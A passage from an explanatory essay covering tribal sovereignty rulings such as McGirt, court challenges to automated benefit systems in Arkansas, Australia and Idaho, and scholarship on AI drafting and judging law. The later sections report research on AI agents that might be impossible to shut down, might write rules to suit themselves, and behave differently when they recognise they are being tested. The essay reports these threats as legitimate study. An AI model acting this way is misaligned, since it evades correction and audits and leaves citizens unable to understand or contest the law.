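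*Lone Wolf* still allowed Congress to break those promises, so the question was whether it had. Oklahoma argued that Congress had ended the reservation piece by piece around 1900. Congress had divided the tribe's land into private plots, many of which passed to outsiders. It had abolished the Creek courts and restricted the tribal government, and in 1907 it had made the territory part of a new state. Oklahoma then prosecuted Indians there for more than a century, and most of the area's residents were not Indian.

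Gorsuch, writing for the majority, answered that Congress had ended other reservations by stating that a tribe ceded its land or that the land returned to the public domain, and no statute did this to the Creek. "If Congress wishes to withdraw its promises, it must say so," he wrote. Federal commissioners had asked the tribe to cede its land in the 1890s and failed, so Congress divided the land instead. Private ownership of a plot does not change which government has authority over it, just as a homesteader's farm remained part of the United States. Congress had weakened the tribe's government by taking away its courts, but had not abolished it. Later practice could help a judge interpret an unclear law, but there was no unclear law here.

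Chief Justice John Roberts dissented. He thought judges should consider all of Congress's actions together, and that a Congress that had dismantled a tribe's courts, taxes and landholdings to create a state could not have meant to keep the reservation. Earlier cases gave him some support, because the Court had often considered who lived in an area and who had governed it. But in *Nebraska v. Parker* (2016), the Court had unanimously held that a long period of non-Indian settlement could not by itself end the Omaha reservation. The Project had organized the briefs in that case, and Berger had helped write one of them. That win probably helped the Creek more than a count of wins would suggest.

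The Court reached McGirt's case partly by luck. Gorsuch had stepped aside in an earlier case about the same reservation, *Sharp v. Murphy*, presumably because it came from his old court. The other eight justices seemed sharply divided and ordered more argument. Then the Court accepted McGirt's petition, which came from the state courts, so that Gorsuch could take part. The Project had six briefs from the first case ready to adapt and added a seventh, from criminal defense lawyers. One brief came jointly from the Chickasaw and Choctaw nations and former Oklahoma officials, who could answer the state's warnings of chaos. The federal government supported Oklahoma.

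In *McGirt*, the Court also avoided the reasoning of *City of Sherrill*, in which the Oneida had lost because of settled expectations, even though at least as many people in eastern Oklahoma had such expectations. Gorsuch wrote that legal rules such as laches could protect those who had relied on the old understanding, but that a long history of breaking a law was no reason to ignore it. The ruling covered about 3 million acres, including most of Tulsa. Oklahoma courts soon applied the same reasoning to the Cherokee and other nations.

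Shemtob's *Justice Gorsuch and what is owed to American Indians* counts more than 30 references to promises in the opinion. Shemtob argues that this concern with promises explains Gorsuch's votes better than his western upbringing does, since other justices from the West were unsympathetic to tribes. It also fits his position in a 2025 voting-district dispute that involved no treaty, where he would have let a ruling against two North Dakota tribes take effect immediately.

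### The narrowing in *Castro-Huerta*

Two years later, the Court restored some of Oklahoma's power to prosecute crimes on reservations. Oklahoma had convicted Victor Castro-Huerta, who was not Indian, of neglecting his Cherokee stepdaughter in Tulsa. After *McGirt*, a state appeals court threw out the conviction because the crime had taken place on the Cherokee reservation. In *Oklahoma v. Castro-Huerta* (2022), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that both states and the federal government can prosecute non-Indians for crimes against Indians on reservations.

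The decision left the reservations in place, and Oklahoma still could not try Indians there for major crimes. But Justice Brett Kavanaugh's reasoning applied beyond Oklahoma, because he treated a reservation as part of the surrounding state, where state law applies unless federal law or tribal self-government displaces it. Marshall had started from nearly the opposite assumption in *Worcester*. Gorsuch wrote in dissent, "Where this Court once stood firm, today it wilts," as the Press Herald reported.

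Each of the eight justices who heard both cases took the same side both times. The difference was that Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who had joined the majority in *McGirt*, died two months after that decision, and Amy Coney Barrett took her seat. Ginsburg might still have voted with Oklahoma in the second case, since the legal questions were different and she had written *Sherrill*. Barrett has not always voted against tribes. Two weeks before the second decision, she gave Gorsuch his fifth vote in a Texas case about tribal gambling.

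Lower courts are still deciding how broadly *McGirt* applies. Alicia Stroble, a Creek citizen who works for her nation and lives on private land within the reservation, argued that she was exempt from state income tax. The Oklahoma Supreme Court ruled against her, and in April 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear her appeal.

### Navajo water and Native children

In June 2023 the Court decided two major cases a week apart, with opposite results. Both had the Project's help.

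In *Arizona v. Navajo Nation*, the Navajo argued that their 1868 treaty required the government to assess how much water they needed and plan how to secure it. Everyone agreed that the treaty had reserved water along with the land, but the Court held, five to four, that the United States did not have to take active steps to provide it. Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, pointed out that the treaty required the government to do specific things, such as build a school, and did not mention water. Gorsuch answered in dissent that the Navajo wanted only for the government to find out what water rights it held in trust for them. More than 150 lawyers and scholars had worked on the case, producing eight supporting briefs.

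The ruling weakened the trust responsibility. A tribe now has to find a specific duty in a treaty, statute or regulation before a court will enforce it. This requirement is strange because the trustee wrote those documents.

*Haaland v. Brackeen* concerned the Indian Child Welfare Act of 1978, which Congress passed because state agencies and private adoption services had been removing large numbers of Native children from their families. The act gives relatives and tribes priority when a Native child needs a new home. Texas and several non-Indian foster and adoptive parents argued that Congress had no power to pass the act, that it unlawfully ordered state officials to carry out a federal program, and that it discriminated by race.

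The Project had been preparing since 2013, when it lost a case about the same act after the other side ran an effective media campaign. It followed new challenges through the lower courts and identified *Brackeen* early as likely to reach the Supreme Court. When a federal judge in Texas struck down much of the act, 123 tribes had already signed a brief. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, 497 tribes and 62 Native organizations had signed. Separate briefs came from 87 members of Congress from both parties, 23 states, the main medical associations and former foster children. The Project and the Fund spent more than 7,000 lawyer hours on the case and ran their own publicity campaign.

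The Court upheld the act seven to two. Barrett's majority opinion rejected the first two arguments but did not decide whether the act discriminates by race, because none of the challengers had standing, the legal right to raise that question. In May 2026 foster parents in Minnesota asked the justices to decide that question in a case about twins eligible for membership in the Red Lake Nation.

Barrett's reasoning also depended on plenary power, the doctrine of *Lone Wolf*. Gorsuch, joined by Sotomayor and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, wrote separately that the Constitution gives Congress a narrower power, which was still enough to justify the act. In a 2025 opinion, he called plenary power a theory that "should make this Court blush," as quoted in The New Republic's *Neil Gorsuch's Lonely Quest to Fix Indian Law*. Only Justice Clarence Thomas, who had voted to strike down the child welfare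 law, joined that opinion. Both men want to limit Congress's power over tribes, but Thomas's limits would also remove federal laws that protect them.

### Two terms without a decision

The Supreme Court did not hear and decide any Indian law case in its 2024 or 2025 term, according to the Tribal Supreme Court Project's *Memorandum Update of Selected Cases During the October Term 2025* (2026). It had not gone two consecutive terms without doing so since before 1970.

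The Tribal Supreme Court Project began by trying to keep cases away from the justices, so the 2025 term could be a success for it. The Court turned down ten of the petitions the Project was following, and about half of those refusals preserved rulings that tribes had won. One refusal protected the Stillaguamish, the small fishing tribe from Boldt's case, whose neighbor was suing it over a boundary. But the justices also refused to hear the Chinook Indian Nation, which was seeking federal recognition, and a Michigan tribe that objected to a treaty-fishing settlement. When the Court takes no tribal cases, it also leaves the tribes' losses in place, including *Castro-Huerta* and *Navajo Nation*.

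The lull in tribal cases at the Supreme Court may not last. The justices have asked the solicitor general whether they should hear a Canadian mining company's appeal over pollution of the Columbia River, according to Law360's *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Tribal River Claims*. Another case could come from Oklahoma. Pablo (2026), in *U.S. appeals court to hear two major Oklahoma tribal sovereignty cases*, reported that Gorsuch's former court was to hear arguments on November 17 about the Creek Nation's authority over citizens of other tribes and the status of the Osage reservation. In 2010 that court ruled that Congress had ended the Osage reservation more than a century earlier.

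## People who challenged automated decisions in human courts

Tribes could read the treaties and statutes that governments used against them, but when Arkansas began using software in 2016 to decide how much home care disabled people received, those who lost care could not find out why. They could still sue the state before a human judge, and their lawsuits, along with a few like them, are the closest existing parallel to challenging an AI-run institution. But the software was far simpler than a modern AI model, and human officials chose to use it.

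### How Arkansas calculated home care

Medicaid, the public health program for people with low incomes, pays for aides who help disabled Arkansans eat, wash and get out of bed. For about 17 years a state nurse assessed each person and decided how many hours of help they needed, up to 56 a week. From January 2016 an algorithm used the answers to a 286-question assessment to sort people into 23 tiers, each of which had a fixed number of weekly hours, from six to 81. Nurses could not move anyone to another tier, according to the Arkansas Supreme Court's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017).

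Only about 60 of the answers affected the result, and on some of them a score of three instead of four could reduce a person's care by dozens of hours a month. The algorithm ranked people by need, but state officials decided how many hours people in each tier received. Upturn's *Calculated Need* describes algorithms of this kind as "political and budgetary tools" that control access to home care.

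State data up to May 2016 showed cuts for 47 percent of the people in the program and increases for 43 percent. Officials said the system was more objective than nurses, who they said were open to favoritism. That is a reasonable worry wherever decisions depend on individual judgment, but the people who lost care said the state had no evidence of bias.

Seven of them, all severely disabled, later sued in state court. Their hours had fallen by an average of 43 percent. Bradley Ledgerwood, a small-town alderman with cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32, though his condition had not changed. Louella Jones, who has cerebral palsy and multiple sclerosis, went from 40 to 19. She testified that she had gone without food because she could not cook, and had sat in soiled clothes until her skin was irritated.

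### The errors that the lawyers exposed

Ledgerwood contacted Kevin De Liban, a lawyer at Legal Aid of Arkansas, which represents people who cannot afford a lawyer. De Liban first sued in federal court in 2016, on behalf of Ledgerwood and an elderly woman named Ethel Jacobs. He knew a computer was involved but learned how the calculation worked only after he sued.

In court, De Liban asked Brant Fries, the University of Michigan professor who had led the design of this family of tools, to work out Jacobs's category from her assessment. After a break, a lawyer for the state admitted that the software had used the wrong calculation. The state restored her hours.

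The company had installed a version of the software that left out diabetes problems. Fries later reported that this had reduced care for about 19 percent of the people in the program, but he did not consider it an error because New York used the same version. The company did admit that it had miscoded cerebral palsy, which gave hundreds of people wrong results, mostly too few hours. The Markup (2020) concluded that without the lawsuit, these people would have had little chance to challenge the results.

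The state had an appeals process, but at one point only nine of 196 people had won an appeal, and most of the nine were Legal Aid clients who won on procedural grounds. To win on the facts, a person with cerebral palsy would have had to find a coding mistake that the agency had missed.

### Winning on notice

The courts ruled against Arkansas on grounds other than these mistakes. Since *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), American governments have had to give people reasons and a chance to be heard before cutting off welfare benefits. The federal judge applied that rule in the fall of 2016 (Brown, Richardson and colleagues, 2020, *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations*). He required the state to tell each person which items on the assessment had led to the cut, but not to explain in full how the algorithm worked. The state rewrote its letters and went back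 to using the algorithm.

Ledgerwood and the six others sued in state court in January 2017 on a different ground. Arkansas agencies must give the public 30 days' notice of a new rule, including a description of its substance. The state's 2015 notice described the merger of two programs and a pay increase for one kind of care. It did not mention the algorithm, which appeared only in the long packet of documents that came with the notice. A letter to people in the program said they would "continue to receive the same services."

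Judge Wendell Griffen found that the plaintiffs would probably win, and in February 2017 he temporarily blocked further cuts to their care. The state's supreme court upheld his order that November. It also rejected the state's argument that the plaintiffs should have appealed within the agency first, agreeing with Griffen that this would have been futile. Neither court decided whether the algorithm measured need accurately.

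In May 2018 Griffen barred the state from using the algorithm until it had properly adopted a rule. Legislators approved an emergency rule the same week, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). Griffen held the department in contempt for "willful defiance," but the Arkansas Supreme Court overturned that finding 5–2, the Democrat-Gazette reported. The department then adopted a new rule through the full procedure, and Griffen lifted his ban. The supreme court dismissed the state's appeal because there was nothing left to decide (*Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, 2019).

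Thousands of people still kept their benefits because of the win, Brown and colleagues found. In 2019 the state replaced the algorithm with another system, which found 30 percent of the people in the program ineligible for any care. The state cut many of them off before they could appeal, according to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by TechTonic Justice, the nonprofit that De Liban later founded. Legal Aid sued again, and the state agreed to pay $460,000 and change its procedures, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case* (2023).

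### Robodebt in Australia

Australia's government made a cruder mistake on a much larger scale, in a scheme Australians called Robodebt. The country's unemployment and student benefits depend on what a person earns in each two-week period. From 2015 the benefits agency compared the earnings people had reported with the yearly totals employers sent to the tax office. If the figures differed and the person did not supply payslips or other records, the agency spread the yearly total evenly over the year and demanded repayment of any benefits the averaged figures did not justify.

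Suppose someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no earnings while on benefits. The benefit is $530 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned between $100 and $250, and by 60 cents for each dollar above that, which is close to the rules of the time.

| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
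|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $2,000 | $0 |
| Benefit paid | $0 | $530 |
| Earnings after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | not claimed | $5 |
| Alleged overpayment | $0 | $525 |

Over 13 fortnights the alleged debt comes to $6,825, to which the agency often added a 10 percent penalty. The person owes nothing. Averaging is accurate only for people whose earnings hardly change, which is rarely true of people who move on and off benefits. To disprove a debt, they often had to find payslips several years old.

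People could see the flaw without an expert, but it was difficult to get a court to rule on it. In 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, decided several times that an averaged income did not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other people with the same kind of debt never learned of his decisions. By not appealing, the government avoided a precedent, as Galanter's insurance company does. In early 2019 Victoria Legal Aid sued in the Federal Court for Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, and the agency reduced her debt to zero before a judge could rule.

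Legal Aid then brought a second case, for Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the agency had taken. In November 2019, shortly before a hearing, the government conceded that officials could not use an averaged income to establish that she owed a debt. The court made orders to that effect without a trial. The law did not authorize officials to demand the money on that evidence.

A class action followed. Justice Bernard Murphy approved its settlement in 2021 and found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million of it. The government dropped the debts, refunded the money and paid $112 million in compensation.

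A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to demand documents and testimony, reported in July 2023. Its head, Catherine Holmes, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal." She found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the law. The class action's lawyers used the new evidence to challenge the earlier settlement, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay largely the same people another $475 million, more than four times the original compensation.

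### Secret formulas in Houston and Idaho

Houston's school district used software from a company called SAS to score teachers, partly on their students' test results, and fired some of them over their scores. SAS treated its method as a trade secret. In 2017 a federal judge let the teachers' union take its claim to trial because, as Brown and colleagues describe, teachers could not check whether their scores were correct. In his view, a district that could not give teachers a fair way to challenge a secret score should stop using the score to fire them, but he did not order SAS to publish its method. He threw out a separate claim that the scores were too inaccurate to be constitutional, because the Constitution lets governments use fairly crude tools. The district settled that October, agreeing not to fire teachers over scores they could not challenge.

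Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, separates this kind of secrecy from the opacity of a system too complex for people to follow. A court can deal with secrecy by ordering disclosure or stopping the decision, but complexity is harder to fix. The Arkansas algorithm takes up only about 20 printed pages, but De Liban still needed its designer's testimony to show what it had done to one client.

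In Idaho, the quality of the formula did matter in court. Around 2011 the state introduced a spreadsheet that set budgets for people with developmental disabilities. By 2012 it had cut the yearly budget of Larkin Seiler, who has cerebral palsy, to $28,000, from $52,000 five years earlier. The state claimed the formula was a trade secret, but lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union obtained it and learned that the state had built it from only 733 of 3,512 records because the rest were incomplete or unreliable. The judge ruled the results were arbitrary enough to violate due process and ordered the state to make sure that everyone facing a cut had a suitable person to help them appeal.

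### What won

When these challenges succeeded, it was mostly on grounds of procedure or legal authority. That makes sense, because a judge doesn't need to know statistics to tell whether an agency published a notice or had evidence of a debt. Procedural wins are also easier to undo, as Arkansas showed when it adopted an emergency rule within days.

Understanding the system helped people even where it did not decide the case. It got Jacobs her hours back and revealed errors that affected hundreds of others. In Idaho it was the basis of the ruling. But hardly anyone could have gained that understanding without lawyers who could make an agency hand over documents and answer questions under oath.

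*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study of such disputes, reaches a similar conclusion. It examines 43 cases in which people made specific demands of a company or public body over its use of AI or other automated systems. The researchers found 87 candidates in a database of AI incidents, academic studies and news reports, and narrowed these down until further cases added nothing new. The cases include disputes over benefit cuts, facial recognition, copyright and a proposed data center.

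Institutions usually resisted. Some blamed the software or the people using it. Air Canada argued that its website's chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own statements, but a tribunal made the airline compensate the customer. Others relied on secrecy or delay. Idaho settled in 2017 and promised a new system, but in March 2025 a judge held the state in contempt for not delivering it. The work was still unfinished in 2026, fourteen years after the lawsuit began.

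By the study's classification, 16 of the 43 disputes led to the abandonment of the system or plan, though some of these were still partly unresolved. Institutions backed down fastest when the harm was obvious and they had an easy alternative. In 2020 Britain's government used an algorithm to grade students whose exams it had canceled, and nearly 40 percent of the grades were lower than the teachers' assessments. After protests and threats of legal action, the government went back to the teachers' grades within days.

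Pi and colleagues advise challengers to argue about procedural rights, so that the institution cannot turn the dispute into a debate about technical performance. Their main examples are Houston and Idaho, and the Arkansas cases also support the advice. But Idaho's judge relied on the formula's flaws as well as on procedure, so challengers should probably look for both technical and procedural flaws. The sample consists of disputes that attracted publicity and leaves out people who gave up after a letter cut their benefits, so it probably makes challenges look more successful than they usually are.

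The lawyers in these cases have begun to pass on what they learned, as the Native American Rights Fund did for tribes. Upturn, TechTonic Justice and the National Health Law Program run a service that gives free technical help to people fighting benefits software. In May 2026, TechTonic Justice and the National Health Law Program joined a lawsuit in Nebraska over a new algorithm that cuts home care.

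### Rights to an explanation

Europeans have broader rights on paper. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, covers decisions that a machine makes alone and that seriously affect a person. It gives the person the right to have a human step in, to give their side and to contest the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it, so a credit agency cannot always avoid the rule by leaving the final decision to the lender.

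In February 2025, the court ruled on what companies must explain about automated decisions. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The judges held that the customer was entitled to know, in clear terms, how the credit check had actually used their personal data to reach its result. A mathematical formula would not be enough, because most people could not use it. A company might comply by explaining how far different personal data would have changed the outcome. Under a procedure that the Houston teachers did not have, a company claiming trade secrecy must show the disputed information to a court or privacy regulator, which decides how much the person may see.

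The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the role an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers many of the uses that the Act classes as high-risk, such as hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, and it applies even if a human makes the final decision. Lawmakers set August 2, 2026, as the right's start date, but the EU has since postponed its rules for high-risk systems of this kind until December 2, 2027. The right depends on the high-risk classification, so it will probably be of little use before then.

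### Why an explanation may not be enough

Contestability, the practical ability to challenge a decision and have it reconsidered, requires more than knowing how the decision was made. Many explanations of automated decisions are what computer scientists call counterfactual. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that it would have approved the loan if she had earned $5,000 more. The Court of Justice suggested providing this kind of information. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, point out that it helps applicants do better next time but is a poor way to find errors in the data or the calculation. An applicant whose income the bank recorded wrongly might look for a better-paid job instead of getting the record corrected.

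*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) proves mathematically that when a standard explanation conflicts with a sound intuition, it shows only that the model is wrong for some case similar to yours. For example, the explanation for a bank's decision on your loan might imply that asking to borrow more would have improved your chances. Nearly every model is wrong in some cases, so this gives the bank no reason to reverse its decision.

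They propose three kinds of evidence that would give it a reason. The simplest is a mistake in the person's data that changes the result when corrected. Another is relevant information the system never considered, such as drafts showing that a student accused of cheating wrote the essay.

The third kind comes from training many models on the same data, in equally justified ways, and comparing their answers. Suppose 60 of 100 such models reject an applicant and 40 approve. If the data justify approval, 60 of the models are wrong, and if they justify rejection, 40 are. So a model picked at random has at least a 40 percent chance of being wrong about this applicant. The calculation assumes that the applicant's data are correct and that the bank has no good reason to prefer the model it chose.

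Both papers also propose letting people run a limited number of test cases through the system. In Arkansas, this could have let a lawyer enter the same answers with and without cerebral palsy and see whether the hours changed as they should. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that Europeans may already have a right to much of this evidence under the GDPR. That is a generous reading of the law, and the Court of Justice has not gone that far.

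Their proof also assumes that the decision maker wants to get each case right by its own standards. A bank that loses money by rejecting good customers may want that, but a state trying to limit its Medicaid spending has less reason to look for people it has shortchanged. The researchers acknowledge that it remains unclear who should provide the evidence and who should mediate when the two sides' interests conflict. In Arkansas, Legal Aid provided the evidence and a judge mediated.

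## If AI systems wrote, judged and enforced the law

The people who challenged software in Arkansas, Idaho and Australia could complain to human judges about agencies run by human officials. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, consider what might happen if AI systems slowly took over the work of both judges and officials. Their argument depends on why governments look after their citizens, and does not require any AI system to seize power.

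Governments look after their citizens partly because people vote, protest and sue. Kulveit and colleagues think governments' dependence on people may matter more, though it is less visible. A state needs workers to tax, clerks to run its offices and soldiers to defend it, so it has an interest in keeping them educated and reasonably content. Even a dictator needs police who will follow orders. In countries that live on oil revenue instead of taxes, this dependence is weaker, and rulers can give citizens less say.

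Law has depended on people in the same way. Most of the people who write, interpret and enforce statutes have some discretion. A police officer can overlook a minor offense, and a soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd. This discretion often worked against tribes, as when Georgia's officials ignored *Worcester*, but it also limited what a government could make its own staff do.

If AI systems wrote, judged and enforced the law, the institutions might look unchanged. Kulveit and colleagues imagine politicians who still hold office but rely on AI systems to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what the current law means. In their more extreme scenario, AI systems draft and interpret laws in ways that suit other AI systems, and the result is too complicated for any person to follow. Citizens would need an AI system's help to find out what the law required.

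Most people already need a lawyer to understand the law, and tribal leaders in the 1850s heard their treaties through two rounds of interpretation. But people can learn the law and become lawyers. John Echohawk knew little about federal Indian law when he started to study it, and a few years later he was practicing it. If the law became too complex for any human to learn, no summer program could train people to argue it.

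Kulveit and colleagues compare humanity's possible future with the position of Indigenous peoples, though they do so when discussing culture, not law. They observe that many Indigenous cultures in North America are in some ways more vibrant than ever, with better tools for artists, digital media that spread cultural knowledge, and closer ties between tribes. Yet these cultures have little influence on the countries around them. Human culture could likewise flourish but become marginal if AI systems produced and consumed most of the world's culture.

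The comparison works for art, but it leaves out the law, where tribes have gained influence since the 1960s. Their record also doesn't fit well with the wider argument, because by 1970 the United States hardly depended on tribes for taxes, labor or soldiers, yet its courts ruled for them. A state can evidently have other reasons to respect a weak group, such as old promises that its judges take seriously. But those judges were human, and Kulveit and colleagues describe a state in which AI has replaced the human judges.

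### Kolt's three roles for AI agents

In *Superintelligence and Law*, the law professor Noam Kolt (2026) expects AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, to become subjects of law, users of law, and makers and enforcers of law. His main example is a startup whose founder hands most of the work to agents.

An AI agent that collects data from websites may break their terms of service. A court cannot hold the agent liable because it is not a legal person. Its conduct can still violate the law, so Kolt calls it a subject of law in practice. The same agent becomes a user of law when it signs a contract to buy data, or needs a court because the seller never delivered. Agents cannot sue in their own names, though some websites already let agents hire people to act for them. Other agents could make law by drafting statutes or judicial opinions, and enforce it by deciding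 which violations to pursue.

A government can punish an AI agent by shutting it down or confiscating its assets, but Kolt doubts that such threats would reliably deter it, and a sufficiently capable agent might be impossible to shut down. An agent told to make as much money as the law allows could exploit loopholes that no human ever notices. An agent with power over the rules could also write them to suit itself, for example by loosening cryptocurrency regulations that got in its way. As a mild precedent, Kolt notes that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, credits several of them as contributors to the "constitution" that guides Claude's behavior.

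Kolt's most specific warnings are about AI agents as lawmakers. He tests their laws against qualities that legal philosophers such as Lon Fuller and Joseph Raz thought any system of law needs. Suppose, for example, that an AI agency took over the salmon fishery in Puget Sound.

| Quality | How AI lawmaking could undermine it | Example in the fishery |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | Rules change faster than people can learn them | The agency resets catch limits every few minutes, so a crew that checked at the dock is breaking the law by the time its nets are in the water |
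| Intelligibility | The reasoning makes sense only to other AI systems | The agency closes a river and gives its reasons in a notation that no biologist can read |
| Possibility of compliance | Rules demand abilities that people lack | Every skipper must watch for thousands of separate risks to the fish at once |
| Generality | A rule fits one person instead of a whole class | Each boat gets its own limit, which the agency adjusts to that boat's past behavior |
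| Publicity | Nobody can look up the rule in advance | A skipper learns the limit from the fine |

Kolt discusses generality and publicity together because a rule that adapts in real time may be neither general nor public. He notes that online communities of AI agents already have such rules, and he thinks that in a legal system they would amount to arbitrary power.

Human officials fail these tests too. Arkansas, for example, did not mention its home-care algorithm in the public notice. Kolt also acknowledges that AI systems might apply rules more consistently than people do, which would strengthen the rule of law. But he fears that they would fail the tests to a much greater degree. A person could keep up with the fishery agency only by letting another AI system watch the limits and steer the boat.

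Most governments catch only some lawbreakers because they have limited staff. AI agents could make enforcement nearly perfect, and Kolt warns that people who wanted to challenge a law might then be punished before they could reach a court. In Washington, the arrests at the fish-ins of the 1960s drew reporters and eventually a federal lawsuit. If an automated system had instead spotted each net and deducted a fine from its owner's bank account, there would have been no arrests to photograph, and few families could have afforded to keep fishing.

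Appeals might also be less useful. Agents for many different tasks are likely to run on a handful of underlying models, so the systems that drafted a statute, judged a case under it and heard the appeal could share the same errors and biases.

Kolt proposes designing agents that respect the law even when nobody is checking. This assumes developers can shape the values of AI systems in advance, which he admits is hard. He also sees a circularity in the plan, since the agents would be following laws that other agents had helped write.

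### AI judges so far

Lawmakers have begun to use AI to write laws. In 2023 the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre passed a law on water meters that ChatGPT had written. The United Arab Emirates has said it plans to use AI to draft national laws, and the US Department of Transportation reportedly wants to write regulations with it, according to Kolt.

Judges have adopted AI more quietly. Surveys suggest that most US federal judges use AI tools in some way, according to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's account of an April 2026 lecture by the law professor Eric Posner. One appeals judge asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, and disclosed this in his opinion, though the point did not decide the case. The American Arbitration Association, which provides private alternatives to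 court, has developed a platform that uses AI to help resolve disputes more cheaply. Datzov (2024), in *AI Jurisprudence*, reports that many courts around the world have adopted their first automated adjudicators.

People disagree about whether AI systems judge well. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an experiment that other researchers had already run on 31 federal judges. The case was a war crimes appeal, and different versions of it changed how sympathetic the defendant was and what precedent required. Sympathy influenced the human judges more than precedent did, while precedent influenced GPT-4o more, much as it had law students. Rewording GPT-4o's instructions did not make it decide like the judges. In another experiment, Posner asked human judges and AI models which jurisdiction's law should govern a dispute. The judges gave inconsistent answers and sometimes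 got the facts or the law wrong, while the models made no mistakes.

Posner does not think this qualifies them to replace judges. He pointed out that a model can give plausible reasons that did not produce its decision, and that judges work within a court hierarchy and under political pressures that would be hard to replicate. He also argued that models learn from published opinions, which record how judges justify their decisions but not always how they reach them. For close cases, he said, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

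Other researchers doubt that the models are even consistent. Jonathan Choi, a law professor, titled a 2025 paper *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges*. A reanalysis of his data in *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) found that the answers of three leading models were between 19.7 and 24.1 percentage points away from the average human answer, while the typical person in Choi's study was 21 to 23 points away. By that measure, asking a model was about as good as asking one person at random.

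The reanalysis weakens Choi's argument but does not settle the question. People make different mistakes, so one judge's odd reading of a word may not affect the next case. If many courts used the same model, its odd readings would recur in all of them.

Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges* describes a larger test in which a researcher named Chen put 100 historical questions about the meaning of legal texts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Across more than 800,000 queries, she found that the models' answers were arbitrary, changed over time and depended heavily on their training data.

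These findings are compatible. Posner's experiments mostly had a settled rule, which the models applied, while Chen's questions were about the meaning of contested words, where there is no agreed answer. The models in the published experiments are also well behind those available at the end of 2026, so the error rates have probably changed. Posner's worry about explanations is more likely to last, because it does not depend on how many answers a model gets right.

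A judge that follows the rules and ignores sympathy could sometimes help a weaker party. The Passamaquoddy won largely on the word "any" in a 1790 statute, and the Creek won because no act of Congress had clearly ended their reservation. The Oneida lost in *Sherrill* when the justices considered the expectations of people living nearby as well as the validity of the old sale. But a strict follower of precedent would also have applied *Lone Wolf* to the Black Hills. Such a judge would protect rights already in the texts but be slow to recognize new ones.

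### Caputo's case for AI in government

Nicholas Caputo argues in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) that AI could make government easier to hold to account. He points out that people already struggle to understand government. The Environmental Protection Agency recently took three years to change one number, its limit on fine particles in the air. It had to process 700,000 comments and published a 200-page explanation. Few judges can assess the science behind such a rule, so they check that the agency followed the right steps, and agencies respond by producing more paperwork.

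Caputo calls what is missing scrutability, meaning how well the people who must oversee or contest a decision can understand it, including who is responsible for it. He thinks AI could make this understanding much easier to get. An agency could publish a chatbot with each proposed rule that answered questions and cited the underlying documents. A disabled person who lost benefits could get a letter naming the missing evidence instead of a form letter. Mistakes might also be easier to fix, because correcting a shared system changes every later case, while correcting one of several thousand human examiners changes very little.

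Federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them "high-impact." Caputo proposes three changes to the law that governs them:

1. **A Model and System Dossier.** For each AI system it relies on, an agency would have to record what the system is for, where its data came from, how well it performs, how it has changed and who is responsible for it. The file would become part of the official record, so challengers could use it in court.
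2. **A trigger for material changes.** An update that significantly altered outcomes or reasoning would count as a change to the rule itself. If a retrained system started judging disability claims by medical evidence instead of work history, for example, the agency would have to give notice and explain the likely effects.
3. **Deference to audit.** Courts would presume that the technical side of a decision was reasonable if the agency had met set standards for testing and independent checks. A challenger could still win by finding a specific flaw.

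The auditors would include units inside each agency, a central office for the systems with the greatest impact, and outside bodies such as the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress.

In the Arkansas case, a dossier would have helped Kevin De Liban, who had to sue to learn how the state had calculated his clients' hours. But deference to an audit might have hurt him. The software left out diabetes problems, which its designer did not regard as an error. An auditor who agreed would have passed the software, and the state would then have started the case with a presumption in its favor.

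Caputo acknowledges that his plan works only if the cost of auditing grows more slowly than the complexity of the systems. Otherwise, he writes, the dossier will be one more layer of paperwork. He also hopes that courts could eventually check an agency's actual reasoning, but this requires reliable ways to align AI systems with the law's goals and to read their internal workings, and neither exists yet. Kolt adds that AI agents often recognize when someone is testing them and behave differently, which makes any audit harder.

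Caputo's plan also keeps humans in charge. AI would help judges, legislators and the public understand what agencies do, and elected institutions would make the decisions about values. His proposals could help prevent an AI-run institution from developing, but they offer much less to someone already living under one, because a dossier is useful only if a person with the power to act on it reads it.

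### Would AI systems respect human property?

All of these proposals assume that humans would still have legal rights. There is a separate dispute, much of it about property, over whether AI systems would honor those rights once they no longer needed humans.

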